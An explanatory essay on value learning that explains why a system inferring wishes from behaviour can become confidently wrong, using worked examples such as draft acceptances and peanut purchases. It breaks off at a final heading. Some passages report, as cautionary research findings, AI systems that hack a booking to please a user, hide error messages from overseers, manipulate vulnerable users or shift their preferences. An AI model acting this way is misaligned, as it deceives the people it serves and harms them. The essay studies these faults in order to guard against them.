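# When an AI system should refuse to update on observed human behavior

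## How a system learns wishes from behavior, and how it becomes sure of the wrong ones

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what a person wants from what the person does. The usual alternative is to write the goal down in advance, which is hard to do well for anything but simple tasks, whereas behavior is plentiful. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) surveys the kinds of behavior that researchers had already used as evidence, such as demonstrating a task, choosing between two motions, pushing a robot's arm aside, and switching the machine off. Even a row of shoes by the front door is some evidence of what a person wants, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

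A *value learner* is a system that infers what a person wants from that person's behavior and acts on the inference. For example, a writing assistant might track which drafts its user rewrites and adjust later drafts to match. A value learner observes only behavior, so it infers wishes using a *human model*, an assumed rule for how likely each behavior is given what the person wants. If that rule is wrong, more evidence can make the learner more certain of a wrong answer, and it may do better not to learn from the evidence at all.

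### From behavior to belief

The learner starts with a *hypothesis space*, the set of wishes it can consider. Researchers usually write a wish as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Before any observation the learner has some spread of belief over these hypotheses, the *prior*. The human model supplies the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed behavior if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the belief after the observation:

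P(wish | behavior) = P(behavior | wish) × P(wish) / P(behavior)

The learner shifts belief toward hypotheses that predicted the behavior well and away from those that predicted it badly. The denominator is the average likelihood across the hypothesis space, weighted by the prior, and it makes the new beliefs add up to one. As a result, the learner always divides all of its belief among the hypotheses it has and leaves none for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

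In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayes' rule to recovering a reward function from a person's actions. They wanted a probability distribution over reward functions because behavior seldom identifies just one; in their opening example, three quite different reward functions explain the same actions. They also assumed that the person's way of acting stays fixed over time. That assumption lets the learner treat each action as separate evidence and multiply the likelihoods, so if each action slightly favors one reward function, enough of them will make the learner nearly certain of it.

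### The noisily rational person

The commonest human model treats people as *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with probabilities that rise exponentially with value. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan use, the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The number β, the *rationality coefficient*, sets how closely behavior follows the assumed wishes. At β = 0 the person picks at random. If one of two options is better by a single unit of reward, the person picks it 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at β = 5. (Some authors write the formula the other way up. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, divide by β,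 so a high value in their work means a more random person.)

The formula remains the default in current research, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as "standard". But it describes people poorly. Dragan (2023) called it "completely wrong" in *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk on this problem, though she allowed that it can be useful. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this criticism to all three of the most commonly used models, arguing that the real relation between preferences and behavior is much more complicated than any of them.

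Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *AssistanceZero*. They built an assistant that helps people construct houses in the video game Minecraft, and tested eight human models against recordings of five players. A model that approximates Boltzmann rationality scored 12.23 on cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts each action. The best of the models that imitate the recordings scored 1.89 on the same episodes of solo building. The Boltzmann-like model also built far faster than the real players, finishing 79 percent of the house in three minutes while they finished 25 percent. Five players is a small sample, and the imitating models had trained on recordings from the same group, but it is hard to attribute a gap that large to either.

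### A hundred drafts

Suppose an assistant writes emails for someone and considers two hypotheses, that the user wants short drafts or detailed ones. In its model of human behavior, a user who wants short drafts accepts a short draft unedited with probability 0.8, and a user who wants detailed drafts does so with probability 0.3. The assistant starts with even odds and sends 100 short drafts. The user accepts 60 and edits 40.

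With only two hypotheses it is easiest to work in odds. Each acceptance multiplies the odds on "short" by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Each edit multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. So the evidence comes to

(0.8/0.3)⁶⁰ × (0.2/0.7)⁴⁰ ≈ (3.6 × 10²⁵) × (1.7 × 10⁻²²) ≈ 6,200

and the assistant ends at about 6,200 to 1 in favor of "short".

The "short" hypothesis predicted 80 acceptances, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, and the actual count was five standard deviations lower. The "detailed" hypothesis predicted 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, and the count was more than six standard deviations higher. Neither hypothesis plausibly explains this user's behavior. The odds of 6,200 to 1 show only that "short" fits better than "detailed", so a learner needs a separate measure of fit to detect that both fit badly.

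The conclusion is also fragile, because it reverses at an acceptance rate of about 56 percent. If the user had accepted 50 drafts instead of 60, the same calculation would have given odds of roughly 800,000 to 1 in favor of "detailed".

Researchers do build systems similar to this toy example. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes PRELUDE, a benchmark in which an assistant writes summaries and emails and tries to infer the user's preferences from the user's edits. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), one of the simulated users, the "weak" one, edits for only a few of its preferences at a time. This matters for the 60 acceptances, because such a user may leave a feature of a draft unedited without liking it.

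### The least wrong hypothesis

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no setting of it generates the data. A value learner is misspecified when no combination of hypothesis and human model available to it generates the observed behavior. The rule linking wishes to behavior may be wrong, as with the drafts, or the right wish may be missing from the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because she wants cups carried close to the table, but the robot can't represent distance from the table. The paper points out that tracking uncertainty carefully doesn't help, because the learner only compares its hypotheses with one another and doesn't check whether any of them is right.

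*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that when none of the system's hypotheses is true, the posterior still concentrates, under fairly general conditions, near the one closest to the true source of the data, called the *pseudo-true hypothesis*. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-probability lost by predicting with the hypothesis instead of the truth. If the user's acceptance rate stays at 60 percent, the loss is about 0.10 per draft for "short" and 0.19 for "detailed", so "short" is pseudo-true whatever the user wants. An earlier paper, *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), shows that the posterior may instead stay confined to a set of several hypotheses without converging within it.

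A bad prior is a much milder problem than a wrong human model. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, whereas more data generally cannot cure a wrong model. This is because the prior enters the product once, while the human model enters it again with every observation. Suppose an assistant starts at 1,000 to 1 against "short", but the user does want short drafts and behaves just as the human model assumes. About 13 drafts will typically bring the odds to even. Now suppose the user wants detailed drafts but is often too rushed to edit, and so accepts 60 percent of the short ones. Each draft multiplies the odds on "short" by about 1.09 on average. An assistant that correctly started at 1,000 to 1 against "short" would reach even odds after about 79 drafts, and with more drafts would become certain that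 the user wants short ones.

A wrong model can still give the right answer, but only if the closest hypothesis is correct about the quantity that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that in regression, for example, a learner can recover the right curve while assuming the wrong shape for the errors around it. There is little reason to count on this with human wishes. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 percent of the time.

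In their fuller example, a simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it to the last day. A learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise predicts that she will start on the first day or never. After she has waited six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate pleasures and discomforts, never assigns that conclusion such a high probability. When Alice finally does the work, the first learner's estimate, which has been confidently wrong for several days, jumps back to roughly where it began, because the learner can now explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise.

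Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that small errors in the human model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range of actions, there is a possible person whose behavior differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, but from whom the learner would infer a badly wrong reward. The proof places the deviations at exactly the actions the learner saw, a worst case that real people are unlikely to match. Hong and colleagues also proved that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model if behavior is log-concave in the reward, which means roughly that making a favored option more rewarding never turns the person against it. Dragan said in her talk that human behavior probably doesn't satisfy this condition but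 almost does. Better human models are therefore worth having, but a designer can't assume that a nearly right one is safe.

### What a learner can do with a piece of behavior

The assistant can respond to the 100 drafts in four ways. It can update fully, as above. It can discount the evidence by using a lower learning rate than usual, so that each draft moves the odds less. It can refuse to update, leaving the odds unchanged. Or it can ask the user.

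An assistant can also ask users what they want, and some systems decide when to do so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that keeps a belief about the user's intent, simulates possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a system trained specifically to ask, which satisfied 44 percent. But a question is worth less when the assistant is more certain. At 6,200 to 1, a question about draft length is worth almost nothing by this calculation, so a wrongly certain assistant won't ask the question that might have corrected it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that trustworthy priors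 and robust likelihoods may not be available.

What people say they want is also fallible evidence. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 50 people. Participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a draft, but their actual choices showed no relation to urgency. Predictions based on what people said about themselves were right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for predictions based on their choices. The difference is modest, and neither method was very accurate.

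Refusing to update is different from disobeying. An assistant refuses to update when it leaves its beliefs about a person's wishes unchanged after observing some behavior, and it disobeys when it doesn't do what the person said. If the user writes "make this one shorter", the assistant can shorten the draft and conclude nothing about the next one. It can also do the opposite, learning from every instruction and then overriding one because its estimate of the user's wishes favors something else. Milli and colleagues study a robot that does this. It treats each order as evidence and then takes whichever action its estimate favors, so it disobeys because of what it has learned. When its model is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the robot serves the person better than a blindly obedient one would. When its model leaves out some of what the person cares about, it can do worse than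 if it had obeyed.

A designer who wants to avoid the assistant's mistake has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. In what ways could this behavior come apart from what the person wants?
2. Does any hypothesis open to the learner explain the behavior acceptably well?
3. Which faults would leave the fit looking good, and what else could expose them?
4. If the evidence is doubtful but not worthless, how much weight should it get?
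5. At what point should the learner stop using it, and what should the system act on instead?
6. How does the system go on following instructions that it has declined to learn from?

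## The ways behavior can mislead a value learner

The user who accepted 60 of the 100 short drafts may like short drafts, or may have been in a hurry, missed a mistake, grown used to whatever the assistant sends, or lent the account to a colleague. In the last four cases, the acceptances don't reliably show what the user wants, each for a different reason. The checklist below covers seven such problems. Most leave some trace in the data, though often a faint one, and several can occur at once.

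### 1. The person cares about something the learner cannot represent

A learner can explain a choice only by the features it tracks. If a user rewrites drafts because they sound too casual for a client, but the assistant tracks only length, it will attribute the rewrites to length or noise. The robot that could not represent a cup's distance from the table had the same problem.

Sometimes a value learner can represent a feature but has never encountered it. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of a robot that never sees lava during training and so cannot learn from people's behavior whether lava is bad. A subtler problem arises when people welcome a feature in small amounts but would object to large ones. For example, a little persuasion may help a student learn, but if the training data contain only small amounts of it,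 the system may conclude that more is always better. Dragan proposes keeping a full probability distribution over reward functions, so that the system stays uncertain about amounts it has never seen.

When a learner's model is missing a feature, the user's behavior usually looks noisy to the learner but orderly when sorted some other way. An assistant that estimated β for this user would get a low value, as if the user hardly cared how the drafts turned out. Sorting the same edits by recipient might show that the user rewrites nearly every draft to a client and almost none to a colleague. If a feature never came up, the data contain no sign of it, and the designer can only ask which situations the data fail to cover.

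### 2. The learner is wrong about which options the person had

The noisily rational formula requires a list of the options that were open to the person, and for most everyday behavior the learner has to assume one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates how that assumption can go wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging, not noticing that the store also has a cheaper pack with dull packaging and more peanuts. A learner that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

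To put numbers on this, suppose the learner considers two hypotheses. Under "value", the cheap pack is worth 2 units of reward more to her than the flashy one, and under "flash" it is worth 2 units less. With β = 1,

P(buys flashy | value) = 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12

P(buys flashy | flash) = e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88

so each purchase multiplies the odds on "flash" by about 7.4, and five purchases multiply them by about 22,000. But if she only ever saw the flashy pack, the sum in the formula has one term and both probabilities are 1. With the correct list of options, ordinary Bayesian updating leaves the odds exactly where they were, however many packs she buys.

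The learner here moves toward the opposite of the truth, because the pack she bought is the worst on its list for someone who wants value. When the person really had several options, this happens only if the list includes a better option that she didn't have and omits the worse ones that she turned down. For example, she might notice two overpriced packs and buy the cheaper one, while the learner's list contains that pack and three bargains from the bottom shelf. The learner would then conclude that she likes to spend money, when she was trying to save it.

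Freedman and colleagues constructed such a case in a simulated grid with patches of lava. The person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Of the routes on the robot's list, that one was the longest and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes and plenty of lava. They also generated cases at random and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list. With both kinds of mistake present, regret averaged 2.1 and reached 24.7. With only one kind, it never exceeded 1.7. Median regret was zero throughout, so a wrong list often did no harm. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a long list, which makes the combination of both mistakes rarer. That would not have helped the peanut shopper, because the list in that case was already too long.

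If the person does something that isn't on the list, the list is certainly wrong, and Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on some safe baseline. The shopper's peanut purchase is on the list, so it doesn't reveal the mistake this way. A designer might notice that she never takes the cheap pack however low its price goes, but it is simpler to point the pack out and see what she buys next time.

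People can also be mistaken about what their options do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who confuses a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state, and so rewards the machine for pressing the wrong one. No reward function can then both produce the outcome the supervisor wants and look correct to the supervisor. They propose that the machine infer which outcome the supervisor expected, since the confusion about switches doesn't change that expectation.

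### 3. The person's errors are systematic

Random errors mostly cancel out as data accumulate, and the noisily rational model allows for them. Systematic errors go in the same direction, so the learner mistakes them for preferences, as it did when Alice put off her paper. Dragan gives the example of addiction, where someone who would like to quit may still, in the moment, give better feedback to an assistant that helps them carry on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that people tend to reward replies that confirm their opinions and often give their rating before any bad effects have appeared.

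In other cases people judge sensibly, but the learner is wrong about how they judge. Systems that learn from comparisons between two clips of behavior often assume that people prefer the clip with more reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that preferences simulated on this assumption do not match human judgments, and instead simulates people who compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play. A clip of a chess player winning a pawn but ruining the position would score well on reward but fall far short of the best play.

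Keeping several hypotheses about what a person wants helps with unfamiliar features, but Dragan says it doesn't correct systematic bias. Designers can look for errors that cluster around deadlines, tiredness or temptation, and for choices the person later reverses. They can also compare hurried choices with considered ones, or refit the data with the suspected bias built into the human model and see whether the inferred wish changes. They generally can't tell from behavior alone, though, whether a pattern is a bias or a wish.

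### 4. The person could not see the outcome

In another of Dragan's examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees their name on the list and gives a thumbs up.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a learner infers from feedback like this. It assumes a noisily rational person who judges each episode by its expected value given what they saw. A learner that doesn't account for what the person could see estimates how good episodes look to them. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. If the person thinks a silent log is likely enough to mean the installation succeeded, the learner concludes that hiding errors is the best policy.

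Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the person sees. Compared with a truly optimal system that looks less good, a system that is optimal only in appearance must either make the person overestimate its results more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or sacrifice real value to stop the person underestimating them, which they call *overjustification*. Telling the learner what the person can see can help. It produced the best behavior in three of four simulated cases, once by luck, but in the fourth the feedback did not contain enough information. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler precaution, training the reward model only on what the person saw, for settings where the model understands the visible material no better than the person does.

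*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from a study in which 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each shopper had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on the chatbot for the product details. One chatbot had been trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. In both cases, a language model stood in for the raters during training. Shoppers gave the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation and 2.65 once buyers had found out whether the product met the requirement. The immediate ratings showed no significant correlation with how well the purchase served the shopper. The second chatbot scored 3.69 and then 3.71, and its immediate ratings did correlate with how well the purchase served the shopper. The same question, put to the same kind of shopper, therefore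 gave fair evidence about the second chatbot and almost none about the first. A designer can only find out which case applies by asking again after the outcome is known, or by checking the ratings against a record of what the system did.

### 5. The person is still learning, or has changed

A person who is new to films may try westerns, musicals and horror before discovering that they love thrillers, and a value learner that treats the early choices as settled preferences will overrate westerns. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how much an observer can infer from such a viewer. Suppose the observer knows only that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks toward zero. Then it can identify the viewer's favorite genre and nothing else, because someone who always picks thrillers might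 dislike everything else or like all genres equally. To find the favorite, the observer can simply assume it is whatever the person chose last.

Ranking the other genres requires the stronger assumption that the viewer gradually settles into noisily rational choice. Such a viewer still sometimes picks a lesser option, so the system can infer the full ranking from how often they choose each genre. The average error shrinks over time, though these results are theorems about idealized viewers.

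Settled preferences change too, and ordinary updating adapts slowly because it gives old and new choices equal weight. If a user wants short drafts, behaves just as the assistant assumes for 100 of them, and then starts wanting detailed ones, the assistant will typically need about 92 more drafts to return to even odds between the two preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same criticism of personalization in general, that assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer and so fail to account for later changes in the user or in society.

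*VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve one user over a long period, specifies how changes in preference should appear in its simulated histories. New preferences show up as experiments and repeated related actions, and abandoned ones as fading interest or rejection. These patterns are its designers' expectations, not measurements of real users, but they suggest fitting the early and late parts of a history separately. If each part fits some hypothesis well but no single hypothesis fits both, the person or their circumstances have probably changed.

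### 6. The system influenced the behavior

Because the assistant in the example sent 100 short drafts and no detailed ones, its record contains no reactions to detailed drafts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this kind of loop in recommender systems, where the data depend on earlier suggestions even if the person's interests never change. The interests may also change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated choices need not show a fixed, independent preference.

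Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a small formal example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see them. Showing him the first one reduces the reward by 100 units, and each later one increases it by 100. A system that maximizes his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. After that his clicks are sincere, but they are poor evidence of what he would have wanted if the system had left him alone. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Every one either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the system would do nothing.

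*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in experiments with real people. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had initially wanted it. A separate 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, found that daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

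Participants in the first experiments were randomly assigned, so an earlier liking for AI can't explain the shift. It is harder to tell whether the AI changed what people wanted or gave them a chance to discover it. If they discovered it, their later choices would be better evidence of what they want than their earlier ones.

Averages can also hide a system's influence on its users. Williams and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. In a therapy setting where only 2 percent of users were easily swayed, the model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged their harmful behavior, while treating the others properly. A check for influence therefore has to look at subgroups. It also needs a comparison, such as the one proposed in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which measures how far preferences under a system diverge from those under a baseline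 policy. A designer could make this comparison by randomly varying or withholding suggestions. Choosing the baseline is partly a value judgment, because nobody's preferences develop free of all influence.

### 7. The behavior is strategic, planted or someone else's

The simplest case is a shared account, where a colleague edits the drafts and the assistant attributes the edits to the owner. People also change their behavior to influence what the system learns. A listener might skip a song they enjoy so that a music service won't play it at work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) cites several studies of users who do this to shape later recommendations.

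Some strategic behavior is meant to help: a person who knows that a robot is watching may choose the actions that teach it most, and a robot that assumes this can learn faster. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching. Suppose a robot is learning whether walking on the grass is allowed. It starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who is just trying to get somewhere, takes either route equally often, so the robot should put the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3. A *pedagogic* person, who is trying to teach, would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was only walking home.

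Milli and Dragan prove that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let U(person, reading) be the payoff when a person of one type meets a robot that assumes one type. Then

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first and last inequalities hold because a robot that has the right model of the person does as well as it can. The middle one holds because teaching is meant to help a literal robot and, by assumption, never does worse than acting literally. So mistaking a teacher for a literal person is safer than the reverse. The proof also requires the person and robot to share a payoff, so it doesn't cover hostile users.

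An experiment tested this on data from 60 people who moved through small grids where some tile colors lost them points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route. As predicted, reading ordinary behavior as teaching was a worse mistake than reading teaching literally. More surprisingly, the literal reading did slightly, though not significantly, better even with people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of these people. Simulations showed that this mixture explains only part of the shortfall, and a human model that predicted the teachers' moves more accurately did not improve the learner's guesses. Together with the proof, the experiment favors literal reading as the default when a designer doesn't know whether users are teaching, though one experiment on small grids can't settle the matter.

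Williams and colleagues note that some people may give feedback strategically to encourage harmful behavior, a practice known as data poisoning. A system that pools feedback would then attribute an attacker's aims to everyone. A sudden burst of similar feedback may indicate planted behavior, and two incompatible patterns in one history may indicate a shared account. A careful attacker can avoid the obvious signs, so it is also worth removing each source in turn to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

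The table lists a trace and a check for each fault. More than one row can fit the same data.

| Fault | Trace in the data | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing feature | Choices look noisy but sort neatly by something the learner doesn't track | Look for patterns in the failed predictions; list situations the data never cover |
| 2. Wrong list of options | Choices outside the list; options the person never takes at any price | Point out the neglected option and watch the next choice |
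| 3. Systematic errors | Errors cluster around hurry or temptation; later reversals | Compare hurried with considered choices; refit with the bias included |
| 4. Unseen outcome | Approval falls when results come to light | Ask again after the outcome; compare ratings with records |
| 5. Learning or change | Early and late behavior fit different hypotheses | Fit each period separately |
| 6. Influence by the system | Choices drift toward what the system offers; no data on what it withholds | Vary suggestions at random; compare with a baseline, by subgroup |
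| 7. Strategic, planted or someone else's | Bursts of similar feedback; incompatible patterns in one account | Confirm who acted; remove each source in turn |

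## Testing whether any hypothesis explains the behavior

Most of the checks in the table test for one specific fault, so a designer has to suspect that fault before finding it. A *fit test* instead checks whether any hypothesis available to the learner predicts the observed behavior acceptably well. If none does, something is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what.

In the drafts example, the 60 acceptances were five standard deviations below the 80 that "short" predicts and more than six above the 30 that "detailed" predicts. A count that low would occur about 4 times in a million if "short" were true, and a count that high about once in two billion if "detailed" were true. A fit test therefore rejects both hypotheses, even though the odds favor "short" by 6,200 to 1.

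The test needs a reasonable amount of data. If the user really accepts 60 percent of short drafts, the number accepted will typically be one standard deviation below what "short" predicts after 4 drafts, three below after 36 and five below after 100. After 36 drafts the odds on "short" are only about 23 to 1, so in this example the test gives a warning while the learner is still far from certain.

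With a lot of data, the opposite problem arises, because the test also detects trivial misfits. If a model predicts that a user will accept 80 percent of drafts and the user accepts 79 percent of 40,000, the model fails by five standard deviations, even though it is accurate enough for any practical purpose. A designer therefore has to decide how large a misfit matters, based on how much harm a wrong update and a needless refusal would each do.

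### Estimating how rational the person looks

Bobu and colleagues build the test into the update by having the robot infer β, the rationality coefficient, along with what the person wants. Designers usually fix β in advance. If one of the robot's hypotheses about what the person wants is correct, the person's behavior will look close to optimal under that hypothesis, and the robot will infer a high β. If the person wants something the robot can't represent, the same behavior will look haphazard under every hypothesis, and the robot will infer a low β.

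The robot keeps a joint belief over wishes and values of β, and updates it with each observation:

P(wish, β | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | wish, β) × P(wish, β)

It then finds the most probable β under each wish. If that value is below a chosen threshold for every wish, the robot raises a flag.

In a simplified version of the drafts example, suppose that a user who wants short drafts gets one unit more reward from accepting a short draft than from editing it, and a user who wants detailed drafts gets one unit less. With β fixed at 1.4, the first user accepts about 80 percent of short drafts and the second about 20 percent, so 60 acceptances out of 100 give odds of more than a trillion to 1 on "short". Suppose the assistant instead considers three values of β (0, 0.4 and 1.4) that start out equally likely. After the same 100 drafts, the most probable value is 0.4 under "short" and 0 under "detailed".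 Both are below a threshold of 1, so the assistant raises the flag. The odds on "short" also fall to about 8 to 1.

The odds fall because a low β makes behavior uninformative. At β = 0, the noisily rational formula gives every option the same probability whatever the person wants, so the likelihood cancels out of Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior. A robot that is certain β = 0 therefore refuses to update, even without a separate rule against updating.

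Estimating β slows down a wrong inference but does not stop it when β is low but above zero. If the user went on to accept 600 of 1,000 drafts, "short" with β = 0.4 would predict the count almost perfectly, and the odds in favor of "short" would exceed 500 million to 1. The designer still needs the flag to stop the inference.

No single threshold works for every problem, because β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the overall size of the reward weights, and they suggest calibrating the threshold on a few simulated demonstrations. What the robot does after raising the flag depends on the job. If it is carrying something with a person, it can stop and ask what she meant. If it is working near someone who occasionally nudges it, it can ignore the nudge and carry on.

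A low β also doesn't show what caused it. The list of wishes may be incomplete, or the person may not choose in the noisily rational way at all, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. The difference matters less for deciding whether to learn from the behavior, since the inferred wish is unreliable either way, but it matters a good deal for deciding how to fix the problem.

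### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

To test the method on real behavior, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three features of a path: its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. It considered 19 ways of weighting them and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

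When participants were told to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to infer the right wish with a high β. The other two passed too close to the laptop. The most probable β was about 100 for the best single demonstration. Pooling all 12 lowered it to about 1, but the robot still identified the right wish. Participants then had to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for. As intended, the robot inferred a low β under every wish, and pooling the demonstrations made this clearer.

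The method failed when the participants started from a different position. They were again protecting their own bodies, but some of their paths also happened to stay far from the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants moved straight past the laptop, and their demonstrations produced a low β. With all 12 combined, the robot was less confident than it was for a well-explained task, though the laptop hypothesis stayed slightly ahead. The variety of paths reduced the robot's misplaced confidence, which would have grown with more paths that avoided both the body and the laptop.

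The opposite mistake occurred when participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table height immediately and kept it there. People naturally lowered it gradually. The robot's hypotheses included the correct one, but a single gradual demonstration looked noisy and supported several of them. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the correct hypothesis clearly.

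Bobu and colleagues chose these four scenarios to show where the method works and where it doesn't, so 10 out of 12 is not an estimate of how often it would succeed in a home. The motion tasks were also simple, with only three features.

### Effort as a clue

A push on a moving robot's arm is too brief for the robot to update a joint belief over many wishes and values of β. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a faster method, which assumes that people avoid wasting effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes the arm down, while someone who wants it upright twists the arm. The twist may also lower the cup a little, but a gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much. So if a push was far harder than necessary for the change it made in the features the robot knows, the person probably wanted something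 else.

The robot first works out which features the push changed. It then computes the smallest push that would have changed them equally, and estimates β from the difference in effort:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. With k = 7, λ = 1 and a push whose squared size is 10, the estimate is 3.5 if the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, and about 0.4 if it has a squared size of 1.

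The robot needs examples to interpret such numbers. Bobu and colleagues told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew which pushes concerned a feature on the robot's list and which did not. The robot can use the spread of β in each group of pushes to calculate the probability that a new push concerns a feature on its list. The size of the update to its reward weights depends on this probability, from a full update at 1 to none at 0.

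In the recordings, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at features missing from the model still noticeably changed the features it did include, and an ordinary learner would have mistaken those side effects for the person's preferences.

A user study with 12 participants then compared a robot that used the method to estimate β with one that learned from every push at a fixed β. The robot carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle, and participants corrected it. Each fault was tested in two tasks, one where the robot could represent the relevant feature and one where it couldn't. The robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret when the feature couldn't be represented (p = 0.001), meaning its path was closer to the desired one in terms of the features.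 There was no significant difference when the feature could be represented (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, and rated the two about equally on completing the task and on understanding what they wanted.

The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same corrections experiments, so they are one body of evidence. Ten of the 12 participants in the user study had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed everyone the desired path beforehand, which removed much of the vagueness that people's wishes ordinarily have. Within those limits the result is encouraging, because caution had no measurable downside when the model was right. The robot avoided learning wrong lessons, but it still didn't learn that the person wanted the cup upright.

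### Testing one feature at a time

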